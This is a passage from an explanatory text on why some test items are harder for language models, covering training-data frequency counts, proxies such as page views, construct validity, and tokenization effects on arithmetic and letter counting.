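Nobody has a record of everything a person has read and heard, so researchers estimate it from age, schooling, textbooks or a general corpus. Each of these is a poor match for any one individual. Ashcraft and Christy's counts, for example, leave out the sums that children do in shops and games. A general corpus gives every learner the same frequencies, although a Japanese student of English and a child in Chicago hear very different words.

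Errors like these usually weaken the measured relationship between exposure and difficulty. A correlation of 0.50 between word frequency and difficulty may therefore understate the effect of exposure on learners, and it is a poor guide to what researchers should find in models. When a developer publishes the pretraining corpus, researchers can count what the model was trained on. If frequency then predicts difficulty only weakly, the cause can't be guesswork about the model's exposure, but the researchers may still have counted the wrong thing, as with the lunch-line letter.

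People are also harder to experiment on. Zbrodoff had to use an artificial task to control practice, because her participants had already done ordinary arithmetic for years.

### When unfamiliar words belong in the test

An item that is harder because of rarity may still be a good item. Testers call the ability or knowledge that a test is meant to measure its *construct*. Santelices and Wilson note that after finding differential functioning, testers must still judge whether the source of the difficulty is relevant to that construct. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, treated validity as a question about the meaning and use of scores, so the same item can be sound for one purpose but not for another.

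To answer "How many balls are there in 12 overs?", a student must know that an over in cricket is six balls, which makes the answer 72. A cricket quiz is meant to test that knowledge, but in a multiplication test the word adds an unrelated difficulty that lowers the scores of students from countries where few people play cricket. A tester can check whether the unfamiliar word is part of what the test measures by adding "an over is six balls" to the question. If the score should still mean the same thing after that change, the word is not part of what the test measures.

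Reading tests are harder to judge, because a large vocabulary is part of reading well. Not knowing a word like "reluctant" is therefore a reading weakness, but a student who misunderstands a passage because of an unexplained wedding custom may only be unfamiliar with the custom because of where they grew up.

Whether frequency should affect a language model's score depends on what the tester wants to measure. The rarity of the numbers is noise in a test of multiplication, but rare terms belong in a test of chemistry because a chemist has to know them. The chemistry tester has no reason to remove the effect of frequency from the score, but still can't treat a low score as evidence of weak reasoning.

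## Counting how often an item's contents appear in training data

How common an item appears to be can depend heavily on what a researcher counts. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) uses the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", whose answer is Florence. Both names appear on many web pages that have nothing to do with the poet's birth. The exact sentence "Dante was born in Florence" is much rarer, but a model could also learn the fact from a page that words it differently.

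### Choosing what to count

The right unit depends on which kind of frequency the researcher wants to measure.

| Unit | Example | Suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word or name | "Dante" | Vocabulary items | Includes unrelated uses of the word |
| Two terms within a few words of each other | 23 near 18 | Arithmetic | Misses pairs that stand further apart |
| Question entity and answer entity in one document | Dante and Florence | Factual questions | The document may not contain the fact |
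| The answer alone | "Florence" | Output probability | An answer can be common for unrelated reasons |
| Mentions of the task | "rot-13" | Ciphers and other named tasks | A page can name a task without an example of it, or contain an example without the name |

Researchers can also compare a whole benchmark with a corpus, for example by word-level cross-entropy, but a single item needs its own count.

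For factual questions, Kandpal and colleagues count the documents that contain both the main entity in the question and the main entity in the answer. They find these documents with an entity linker, a program that identifies the person, place or thing each name refers to. Linking 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. Of 300 matched documents they checked by hand, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and about 40% contained nothing useful.

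Counting the documents that mention both the question's entity and the answer's entity predicted accuracy better than counting each entity separately. Models were more accurate when either entity was common, but this relation disappeared among questions whose two entities shared fewer than five documents. The single counts correlated with accuracy only because common entities tend to share more documents with other entities.

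### Searching a corpus

The counts should come from the corpus used to train the model. This is the Pile for GPT-Neo and Pythia, C4 (a collection of English web pages) for Google's T5, and a version of Dolma for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. An early release of Dolma had about 3 trillion tokens.

*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) presents tools for examining ten such corpora. One is a search engine that returns the number of documents containing a word or phrase. Another tallies the contents of an entire corpus, for example to find the most common sequences of ten tokens. To save memory, it stores a short code in place of each sequence. Two sequences occasionally receive the same code, which merges their counts.

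A document count and an occurrence count can differ a lot. The longest document in the Pile is an encyclopedia of the social sciences with 28 million tokens. It adds only one to a name's document count, even if the name occurs hundreds of times.

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that counts the occurrences of a string of any length. It uses a *suffix array*, a list of every position in the text, sorted by the text that follows each position. A table of counts prepared in advance would be too large, since for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a table covering only five-token sequences would take 28 terabytes.

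Take a corpus of eight words, "the cat saw the dog and the cat". A suffix is everything from one position to the end, so this corpus has eight suffixes. Sorting them alphabetically gives:

| Place in the list | Starting position | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | and the cat |
| 2 | 8 | cat |
| 3 | 2 | cat saw the dog and the cat |
| 4 | 5 | dog and the cat |
| 5 | 3 | saw the dog and the cat |
| 6 | 7 | the cat |
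| 7 | 1 | the cat saw the dog and the cat |
| 8 | 4 | the dog and the cat |

The suffix array is the middle column, 6, 8, 2, 5, 3, 7, 1, 4. Every occurrence of "the cat" starts a suffix, and sorting puts those suffixes next to each other. To count them, the program finds the first row whose suffix begins with "the cat", row 6, and the first later row whose suffix does not, row 8. The count is 8 − 6 = 2.

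The program finds each place by binary search. It checks the middle of the list, works out which half contains the boundary, and repeats with that half. A list of 1.4 trillion entries takes about 40 steps, and on a corpus of that size infini-gram returned a count in less than 20 milliseconds on average. The index takes 7 bytes per token, 2 for the text and 5 for the sorted position, or about 10 terabytes in total. Infini-gram can also find documents that contain both of two phrases, which gives a rough version of the pair count without an entity linker.

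Counts from different tools aren't directly comparable. *What's In My Big Data?* reports 286 billion tokens in the Pile and *Infini-gram* reports 380 billion, probably in large part because the two tools split text into tokens differently.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that uses infini-gram to find the longest passages in a model's answer that occur word for word in the training data, and to show up to ten source documents for each. The tool helps a researcher see where a phrase might have come from, but it starts from the answer rather than a test item and doesn't measure how common an item is. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, used infini-gram to index the 7.4 trillion tokens of training data for the OLMo 3 models, which took 16 large machines seven days.

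### When the corpus is secret

When researchers don't have a model's training corpus, the most direct proxy is to count in a similar public corpus. Kandpal and colleagues compared their pair counts for the same quiz questions across five collections, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put items in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlations were 0.94 to 0.97 among the four collections gathered wholly or partly from the web, and 0.87 to 0.91 between those four and Wikipedia. A researcher can therefore rank quiz facts by frequency fairly well using a corpus the model wasn't trained on. The evidence is weaker for models released in 2026, because their developers may have added large amounts of text unlike anything in those collections.

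Wikipedia page views are the most common proxy for how often an entity appears in training data. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) uses them because entity linking over billions of tokens takes a lot of computation or gives noisy results, and because nobody outside OpenAI could search GPT-3's corpus. Page views measure how many people look something up, which may not match how much people write about it.

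Another model's log probability can serve as a frequency measure for any text, including items with no entity in them. The evidence that it tracks corpus counts is indirect. *Infini-gram* compared how well Meta's Llama 2 and a plain lookup in the Pile predicted the next token of human-written documents. The lookup did better on tokens to which Llama 2 gave a high probability, but it still got more than 20% right where Llama 2 did very badly, so the two measures overlap without being interchangeable.

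Asking a model to judge what is obscure also has limits. Li (2026) asked GPT-5 to write factual questions at several levels of obscurity for *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. About 82% of the questions fell into the two easiest of seven levels, whatever level Li requested. A model cannot write a question about a fact it doesn't know, so the hardest questions have to come from databases.

### Exposure, page views and models' judgments for 2,000 entities

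Mozafari and colleagues tested two of these proxies against true counts. They drew 5,000 entities of each of five types (people, places, organisations, artworks and products) from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They counted how often each entity's name and unambiguous aliases occurred in the OLMo 3 corpus, then kept the 200 rarest and the 200 most common entities of each type, 2,000 in total. They added up page views from July 2015 to December 2024, when the corpus ends.

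They also asked two OLMo 3 models to score each entity's popularity from 0 to 1,000 and, separately, to pick the more popular of two entities. A statistical formula turned many such comparisons into a ranking. The table gives each signal's rank correlation with the corpus counts, averaged over the five types.

| Signal | All entities | Rarest 200 per type | Most common 200 per type |
|---|---|---|---|
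| Wikipedia page views | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Smaller model, score | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Smaller model, comparisons | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Larger model, score | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Larger model, comparisons | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

Mozafari and colleagues take the correlation of 0.76 as evidence that exposure and real-world popularity go together, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because they left out the middle of the range. A signal that ranked every common entity above every rare one, but ordered the entities at random within each group, would still have a correlation of 0.75 over all entities, because three quarters of the variation in rank lies between the two groups. Page views did about as well as such a signal would.

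The study therefore supports using page views to separate famous entities from obscure ones, but gives little reason to trust them for ranking one obscure entity above another. The correlation of 0.10 may be partly due to the small differences among very rare names, since correlations are usually lower within a narrow group. The study has no results for the thousands of entities in between, where most test items probably fall.

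The larger model's popularity judgments correlated with the corpus counts more strongly than page views did, especially for rare entities, as the frequency explanation predicts. But the comparison includes only correlations with corpus counts. To show that the judgments agree with exposure more than with page views, it would also need the correlation between judgments and page views. The study also measured what the models consider popular rather than what they know, and a model may recognise a name as famous without being able to answer a question about it.

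### Does frequency predict factual recall?

Frequency should matter most for isolated facts, such as Dante's birthplace, because a solver can't work them out by reasoning. Kandpal and colleagues tested models from 2021 and 2022 on two sets of quiz questions. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training), answered about 25% of questions correctly when around 10 training documents contained both the entity in the question and the entity in the answer. It answered more than 55% correctly when around 10,000 did, a gain of roughly 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents.

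A correlation like this could have some other cause, so they also changed the corpus. They trained a model on C4, chose quiz questions with varying numbers of relevant documents, deleted all of those documents (about 30% of C4), and trained a second model on the rest. Both models did badly on questions that originally had few relevant documents, and the difference between them was small. The second model did significantly worse on questions that had many.

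The experiment's obvious weakness is that the second model, with less text, trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues dealt with this by examining only the questions whose documents they had deleted, but a slightly worse model would do worse on those as well. A comparison with questions whose documents stayed in the corpus would have shown how much of the drop in accuracy came from the deletions. Even so, slightly weaker training is unlikely to explain the drop, because it was largest for the questions that lost the most documents.

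Mallen and colleagues came to similar conclusions using page views. They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions generated from database entries, which ask things like who directed a film or what someone's occupation is. For GPT-3, the correlation between the logarithm of page views and a correct answer was roughly 0.4 on some kinds of question. For a much smaller model it was about 0.1. On questions about which country something is in, page views made no visible difference, and models did well throughout. Mallen and colleagues suspect that models guess these answers from the names, which would mean that frequency matters less when the item itself contains a clue.

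Their results also suggested that larger models would not help with rare facts. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion parameters scored about 16% and GPT-3 scored 19%. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy did improve with size, but so slowly that they estimated a model would need over a quintillion parameters to match people on rare questions.

Models from 2025 and 2026 do much better on facts from Wikipedia than that suggests. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts and separated facts a model has stored from facts it can recall. To check storage, they gave the model the text of the Wikipedia article up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words, and asked it to continue or to answer a question about the missing fact. To check recall, they asked four questions without the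 article, two of them reversed to give the answer and ask for the subject.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. When it had to answer immediately, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored and 63.3% of the rare ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that rare facts are mostly present in the model but harder to retrieve.

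That conclusion depends partly on the scoring. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as recalled only if it passes all four questions, which explains some of the gap between storage and recall. The comparison between rare and popular facts is fairer because both groups face the same tests. The model failed to store rare facts 11 times as often as popular ones (5.5% against 0.5%), but it failed to recall stored facts only 2.4 times as often when they were rare (36.7% against 15.4%). By these ratios, frequency affects storage more than recall.

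Letting Gemini 3 Pro think before answering raised its recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular facts by 11.3, narrowing the gap between them from about 21 points to 12.5. These questions need no chain of inference, so the extra thinking went into finding the answer. A reasoning model can therefore need more thinking to recall a rare fact than a common one, even though the item requires no more steps of inference.

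Other results from 2026 show how much the effect depends on the model. *Beyond Questions* sorted 600 entities by the number of database statements about them and measured how many known facts each model produced, and how many of the facts it produced were right:

| Model | Known facts produced, least popular entities | Known facts produced, most popular entities | Facts produced that were right, least popular | Facts produced that were right, most popular |
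|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 47% | 69% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 47% | 37% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9% | 9% | 46% | 43% |

In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 produced more facts about popular entities but was also wrong slightly more often. Llama 4 Scout produced so few facts overall that popularity could make little difference. The same floor effect may explain why Mallen and colleagues found the weakest correlations with popularity in their smallest models. *ShadowBench* (2026), which tests recall with the entity's name hidden, found that popularity bias grew with model size and that the strongest models did better on popular entities in every category.

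How hard a fact appears to be also depends on the scoring rule. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) used 1,094 questions about little-known facts with several documented answers. The three strongest models almost always produced at least one verified answer, but the best model with over a trillion parameters produced all the verified answers only 52% of the time. A test that accepts any one answer would make these facts look easy.

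Rephrasing a question can also change the answer. In *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models*, Bajpai, Masud and Chakraborty (2024) asked Llama 2 models each PopQA question in ten wordings and found that the quality of the answers varied more for popular entities. A model that fails an obscure question in all ten wordings shows no variation, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that models know popular facts less reliably. Calderon and colleagues, however, found no significant effect of wording.

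### Is specialised knowledge itself a demand?

Someone who favors the demand explanation can accept all these results and argue that rare facts are more demanding. The definition of demand includes knowledge, and few solvers have the knowledge needed to answer an item about an obscure painter.

Kandpal and colleagues tested the objection that questions about rare facts are harder in some general way. Human raters who could read the relevant Wikipedia text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data. Language models that received the right paragraph showed roughly the same pattern. Questions about rare facts are therefore no harder to understand. But the raters and the models both had the necessary knowledge in front of them, so the result doesn't address the demand of knowing the facts.

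One of Li's questions asks what year the Battle of Hastings was fought (1066), and another asks what year the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded (1810). Each answer is a single date that a solver either knows or doesn't. A rater could call the second question more demanding only because fewer people have come across the answer, which is a judgment about frequency. For isolated facts like these, knowledge demand explains nothing about difficulty that frequency doesn't already explain.

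The retraining experiment supports the same conclusion. Both models answered the same quiz questions, with the same cognitive demands, but the questions were harder for the model trained without the relevant documents. A rating based on the questions alone could not have predicted this difference.

In postgraduate chemistry, a student has to understand easier material before the harder material makes sense. An item can therefore be hard for a model even if its training data covers the topic well, because the model hasn't learned the material the topic builds on. Most studies of factual recall deliberately avoid such items. Li, for example, removed every question that a solver could answer by applying a rule.

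Li's results suggest that models' factual knowledge and reasoning improve in different ways. Across 93 models with published sizes, accuracy on his factual questions rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters. But newer models scored no higher than older ones of the same size, although small models have improved quickly on reasoning benchmarks. His seven levels of obscurity aren't evidence that frequency predicts difficulty, because he moved or dropped questions when the answers of six reference models didn't fit the assigned level.

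### Errors in the counts

Counts can be too high when a name refers to several things. The alias "us" for the United States matches a common English pronoun, so Mozafari and colleagues had GPT-4.1 remove ambiguous aliases before counting. Counting such aliases produces items with enormous counts that models still get wrong. Ambiguity can also make an item look harder than it is. Li found that "Putnam" in a question could mean a town in Connecticut or a county in Florida. After he added details such as the country or region, about 30% of his hardest candidate questions proved considerably easier. Sixteen of the researchers in his hardest group weren't computer scientists, although the questions assumed they were.

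Duplicated documents inflate counts. Elazar and colleagues found that duplicates make up more than 60% of the documents in the Pile, partly because its builders deliberately repeated some sources, and about half of those in RedPajama, another public corpus. A high count for a long, oddly specific phrase, such as the standard text that blog software adds to every page, is a sign of duplication. Whether to remove duplicates depends on the purpose of the count. The model processed every copy, but it probably learned less from a hundred copies of one page than it would have from a hundred different pages. Counting both total and distinct documents shows whether removing duplicates changes the conclusion.

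Like the word frequencies in vocabulary tests, these counts are so uneven that researchers should take their logarithm. Suppose that accuracy rises from 25% at 10 documents to 55% at 10,000. A straight line fitted to the raw counts would predict a gain of only 0.3 percentage points between 10 and 110 documents. Using the logarithm would predict a gain of about 10 points, which is much closer to what Kandpal and colleagues observed. A straight line through the raw counts also lets a few very common items dominate the fit. Since zero has no logarithm, researchers have to add a small number to every count or drop items with a count of zero. Kandpal and colleagues dropped them because they thought a zero was probably a linking error, but this may also have removed some of the rarest facts.

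Exact matching misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after renaming the variables, which doesn't change what the program does. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace was far worse than a rival method at ranking the true source first, because every new name broke the match into short pieces that many documents share. Similarly, a test item can get a count near zero even though the model has seen its contents many times in other wordings. A possible sign of this error is that even small models get supposedly rare items right. Searching for several wordings, or for the two entities in a fact rather than a whole sentence, reduces the error.

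A count of the pretraining corpus leaves out everything the developer added later. OLMoTrace covers all the stages of training for OLMo 2, where the instruction and reinforcement data added after pretraining total only 1.6 billion tokens, compared with 4,575 billion in pretraining. When OLMo correctly solved a problem from the 2024 AIME, OLMoTrace found one step of its calculation, the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, word for word in this later data. The OLMoTrace paper warns that such a match doesn't prove the document caused the answer. But a researcher who had searched only the pretraining corpus would not have known that the model had trained on this step. A pretraining count leaves out even more for reasoning models, because they also train on solutions they generate themselves.

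## Ruling out tokenization

Before a model processes text, a program called a *tokenizer* divides it into tokens. The tokenizer usually keeps strings that are common in training text whole and splits rare ones into several pieces. When a model does worse on a rare word, it may have learned less about the word, or the pieces may be poorly suited to the task. The effect of splitting can also be mistaken for an effect of cognitive demand, because longer words and numbers take more tokens as well as more steps.

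### Building a tokenizer

Most large models use byte pair encoding. It starts with a sample of text and a vocabulary of single characters. It then counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in the sample, joins the most common pair into a new token, and repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches a set size.

Suppose a sample contains "the" six times, "then" three times and "hen" twice. The pair h-e occurs 11 times, t-h 9 times and e-n 5 times, so the first new token is "he". The most common pair is now t-he, with 9 occurrences, so the second is "the". The third is "then", because the token "the" comes before "n" three times and the token "he" only twice. If the algorithm stops there, "then" is one token and "hen" is two, "he" and "n".

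The method gives haphazard results with numbers. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) shows that GPT-3's tokenizer had single tokens for some three-digit numbers but not others, with no clear pattern except in a few cases, such as multiples of 10. According to *Right to Left Integer Tokenization* (2024), recent years also got their own tokens because people write them often.

Many later models use simpler schemes for tokenizing numbers. Gemma 2, Mistral and Qwen 2 read numbers one digit at a time. Newer Llama versions and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of up to three digits, as *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes. Both schemes give 23 and 24 the same number of tokens, so in these models tokenization would not explain an accuracy gap between the two numbers like the one Razeghi and colleagues found.

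If researchers count tokens, their frequency counts can also reflect how the tokenizer splits text. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) count words for this reason in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*. This gives a cleaner measure of frequency, but the model still reads the item as tokens.

### Which digits line up

Consider 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, an example from Singh and Strouse. A tokenizer can split it in several ways:

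| Split | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threes from the left | 830 208 0 | 352 945 6 | 118 315 36 |
| Threes from the right | 8 302 080 | 3 529 456 | 11 831 536 |
| Single digits | 8 3 0 2 0 8 0 | 3 5 2 9 4 5 6 | 1 1 8 3 1 5 3 6 |

When the digits of 8,302,080 + 3,529,456 are grouped in threes from the right, each token of the answer is the sum of the two tokens above it: 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831 and 8 + 3 = 11. When they are grouped from the left, the first tokens, 830 and 352, add up to 1,182, which doesn't fit in one token. The answer's first token is 118. A carry from 208 + 945 raises the remaining 2 to 3, and that 3 becomes the first digit of the next token.

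The March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split numbers into tokens from the left. Singh and Strouse could send them only text, so they forced a split from the right by writing numbers with commas, as in 8,302,080. On 90 additions of numbers with seven to nine digits, the commas raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4.

They then gave GPT-3.5 a larger set of 1,300 sums. Without commas, it got only 8.25% right when the answer had more digits than either number, as in the example. In almost all of its failures on these sums, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong. When the answer had no more digits than the longer number, it got just 56 of 900 wrong.

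With commas, GPT-3.5 missed only 25 of the 1,300 sums, even though the carries were exactly the same. This counts against cognitive demand as the explanation for its errors without commas, although anyone who ignored tokens would probably accept it, because an answer gains a digit only when there is a final carry. The number of carries also made no visible difference to accuracy once Singh and Strouse set aside the sums without commas whose answers gained a digit.

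Commas are common in written numbers, so familiarity could have explained the gain from adding them. Singh and Strouse therefore tried spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs, as in 8#302#080, and accuracy was similar. Extra tokens might also have given the model more room to compute, but adding spaces around the plus and equals signs didn't help. The frequency of the answer's tokens also explained little. When GPT-3.5 wrote a wrong token in a sum without commas, the wrong token was more common than the right one 56% of the time, against 50% by chance. Singh and Strouse had to estimate frequency from the order in which the tokenizer created its tokens, which is only a rough guide.

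The gap between the two splits shrank in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume is a smaller model. *IGC* (2025) reports that a later model, Llama 3.1 8B, also groups digits in threes from the left, so which token holds the thousands digit depends on the number's length.

GPT-3.5 could also correct the problem itself. When examples in the prompt led it to repeat the sum with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the sum was given with commas. A reasoning model can do the same in its chain of thought, so this kind of error is probably most common in tests that require an immediate answer.

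Single-digit tokens always line up, but they create a different difficulty. A model writes the leftmost digit first, before it has worked out the carries. In 186 + 215 = 401, the tens add up to 9, so the first digit is 4 rather than 3 only because of the carry from the units. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) examined the internal states of Gemma and Mistral as they wrote the first digit of a sum. It found some information about the next digit and little about the one after that.

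### Counting, reversing and shifting letters

GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry". To count the r's, a model must have learned that these tokens contain zero, one and two, and then add those numbers. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, points out that this method works for any word, because a word's letter count is the sum of its tokens' counts, and a model could in principle store the letter counts of every token in its vocabulary. Splitting words into tokens therefore doesn't make counting their letters impossible.

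Reversing a word or shifting its letters also depends on the order of the letters within each token. "Strawberry" becomes "yrrebwarts" in reverse and "fgenjoreel" in rot-13. Neither is a word, so a tokenizer will probably split them differently from the original, and the model can't convert one token at a time. Cipher studies control for this by using only two-token words or by including token counts in the analysis.

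Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, compared word frequency and counting difficulty as predictors of errors. They gave eight models 10,000 English words and asked for the count of every letter. GPT-4o, the best of the eight, made a mistake on 17% of the words, and most of the others made mistakes on more than half. Because the training data was secret, they took word frequencies from a public set of a trillion words. The table gives the range of each factor's rank correlation with errors across the eight models. A positive correlation means that errors rise as the factor increases.

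| Property of the word | Correlation with errors |
|---|---|
| Frequency of the word | −0.05 to 0.02 |
| Average frequency of its tokens | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Number of tokens | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Number of letters | 0.40 to 0.59 |
| Repeated letters (letters minus distinct letters) | 0.45 to 0.72 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from the counting, and that frequency and tokenization matter little. They also found similar error rates for letters that appear twice in one token and letters that appear once in each of two tokens.

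The result for word frequency is weaker than it looks because nearly all the comparisons are between one rare word and another. The 10,000 words were drawn at random from a list of a third of a million, so only about 300 of them would be among the 10,000 most common words in English. The correlations also overlap. A longer word tends to have more tokens and more repeated letters, and it gives the model more chances to make a mistake when one wrong letter makes the whole word wrong.

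The frequency of the answer may also matter. Most letters occur in a word once or not at all, and Fu and colleagues suggest that models may favour those counts because they were the most common in training. When a letter occurred two or three times, most of the wrong answers were too low. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) had small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models count a letter that occurred one, two or three times. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing, and the Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1". Yet the correct count was recoverable from the models' internal states, and later layers then lowered its probability, so tokenization had not hidden the letters from these models.

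*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025), a larger successor study, found that the effect of tokenization depends on the task. It tested seven models on 175,000 strings of four to ten characters. When models counted a letter, the number of tokens had an average correlation of only −0.05 with a correct answer, compared with −0.21 for the length of the string and −0.31 for the number of times the letter occurred. When GPT-4o had to find a letter's position, its accuracy fell as the token containing the letter got longer. This was the strongest effect among the six properties examined, with correlations of about −0.25. The effect is modest, but reversing and shifting letters also depend on position, so tokenization probably matters more for them than for counting. All seven models had to answer with a number alone, without spelling out the word first.

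### The controls and their costs

| Control | Question it answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Use only items with equal token counts | Are rare items still harder when they have as many tokens as common ones? | Excludes many rare strings, and needs a new set of items for each tokenizer |
| Include token count as a predictor in a regression | How much of the gap goes with the number of tokens? | Token count rises with both length and rarity |
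| Put separators between characters or groups of digits | Does accuracy change with the split? | The new text is longer and unusual |
| Compare models with different tokenizers | Do models with different splits fail on different items? | The models also differ in size and training data |
| Train models that differ only in their tokenizers | Does the tokenizer cause the difference? | Expensive, so the models are usually small |
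| Test a byte-level model, which reads the raw units of stored text | Does the gap remain without a learned vocabulary? | The results may not apply to ordinary models |

Items with the same number of tokens can still be split differently. The number 8302080 can be split into three tokens as 830, 208, 0 or as 8, 302, 080, and GPT-3.5 did far better with the second split. Matching words on token count by using only single-token words can also shrink the measured effect of frequency, because it excludes most of the rarest words, which seldom have tokens of their own.

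Whether to include token count in a regression depends on the question. If rarity causes words to be split into more tokens, and splitting causes errors, then holding token count constant removes part of the effect of rarity. This is correct for testing whether rarity affects errors in ways other than through splitting, but misleading for predicting how much worse a model will do on rare items.

Adding separators can make frequency a confound again. Uzan and Pinter object that "s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y" is unlike ordinary training text, so a model may fail on it because it is strange. Singh and Strouse saw this with separators that kept the left-to-right digit groups. These separators often lowered accuracy, and GPT-3.5 sometimes added zeros to the end of a number. Trying several separators, as they did, reduces the risk that the result depends on one of them. Boman suggests giving the model a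 different token sequence for exactly the same text, which requires direct control of the model's input.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small models that differed only in tokenization. The task was adding three-digit numbers with the digits reversed, so that carries run from left to right. Models that wrote the answer one digit at a time learned reliably, however they read the question. Models that wrote it as one token did not. The accuracy figures for the best versions of each model fit this less neatly:

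| Question | Answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 100% |
| Single digits | One token | 98.9% |
| One token per number | Single digits | 98.6% |
| One token per number | One token | 85.3% |

The form of the question seems to matter as well as the answer's tokens, at least for the best runs, because otherwise the second row would be close to the fourth. A tester should therefore check the tokens in both the question and the answer. Few researchers report either. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning and found that 69% compared models with different number tokenization without mentioning it.

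Byte-level models such as MEGABYTE do not use a vocabulary built from frequent strings. Singh and Strouse suspect that these models will have their own biases, since MEGABYTE still processes bytes in groups.

### Recognising a tokenization effect

If tokenization causes a gap, accuracy should change when the same text is split into tokens differently, errors should cluster at token boundaries, and models with different tokenizers should fail on different items. The addition results fit the first two predictions. Apart from the failures on the fourth digit, nearly all of GPT-3.5's errors were off by one, and 75 of those 77 fell on the last digit of a token.

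If rarity has its own effect, rare items should remain harder when they are split into tokens the same way as common ones, when several separators are tried, and in models with different tokenizers. An effect of cognitive demand should also remain under these conditions. For example, Fu and colleagues found that models miscounted repeated letters about as often when the letters were in one token as when they were spread across two.

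*1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested models on arithmetic problems with the digits written in other scripts, such as Devanagari or Thai. Average accuracy fell by 66% to 87%, depending on the model. Other scripts often need more tokens per digit, so the regression included both tokens per digit and script. Each extra token per digit multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 0.82. Perso-Arabic digits had the smallest penalty of any script in the analysis, but they still multiplied the odds by 0.28 after this adjustment. Three extra tokens per digit would multiply the odds by 0.55, a smaller penalty, so tokenization can't account for the whole gap.

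But the remaining penalty didn't follow frequency closely. Kannada digits were rarer than Gujarati digits in the text that Reddy and colleagues sampled, but had a smaller penalty. The researchers also had to leave out Gemini 2.5 Pro and five of the scripts because accuracy was too low to analyse.

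## Arithmetic: how often a number appears or how large it is

Razeghi and colleagues found that GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters, was more than 20 percentage points more accurate when multiplying with 24 than with 23, although it reads each number as one token. Across the numbers under 100, accuracy correlated strongly with how often a number appeared in the training data. But common numbers also tend to be small, round or easy to divide, and those properties make arithmetic easier for any solver.

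### What the experiment measured

The study covered GPT-J and two smaller GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile by the research group EleutherAI. Razeghi and colleagues split the Pile's text at white space and counted every whole number of fewer than seven digits. They also counted how often terms occurred within five words of each other. Splitting at white space probably missed many numbers with punctuation attached, such as "23" followed by a comma.

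For multiplication and for addition they wrote 5,000 questions like "What is 23 times 18?", with first numbers under 100 and second numbers from 1 to 50. Each prompt began with 0, 2, 4, 8 or 16 solved examples. They averaged accuracy over five random selections of examples, and over all the questions with the same first number. Their main measure is the performance gap:

gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of numbers − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

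There are about 100 first numbers, so this compares the ten most common with the ten rarest. Even the rarest occur millions of times in the Pile, the model's training data. The table gives GPT-J's results.

| Task | Solved examples | Correct answers | Gap, ranking by the first number | Gap, ranking by the first number near the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9% | 77.6 points | 89.9 points |
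| Addition | 2 | 88.2% | 16.8 points | 21.9 points |
| Multiplication written with # | 16 | 11.0% | 39.6 points | 42.6 points |
| Addition written with # | 16 | 26.2% | 38.5 points | 49.9 points |

A gap of 77.6 points means that GPT-J got at least 77.6% of the multiplications right with the most common first numbers and at most 22.4% with the rarest. In the last two tasks, the questions were of the form "What is 23 # 18?", and the model had to infer from the examples whether # meant "times" or "plus". GPT-J usually failed, but its correct answers were still concentrated on common numbers. The two smaller models were less accurate at ordinary arithmetic, and they also succeeded mostly on common numbers.

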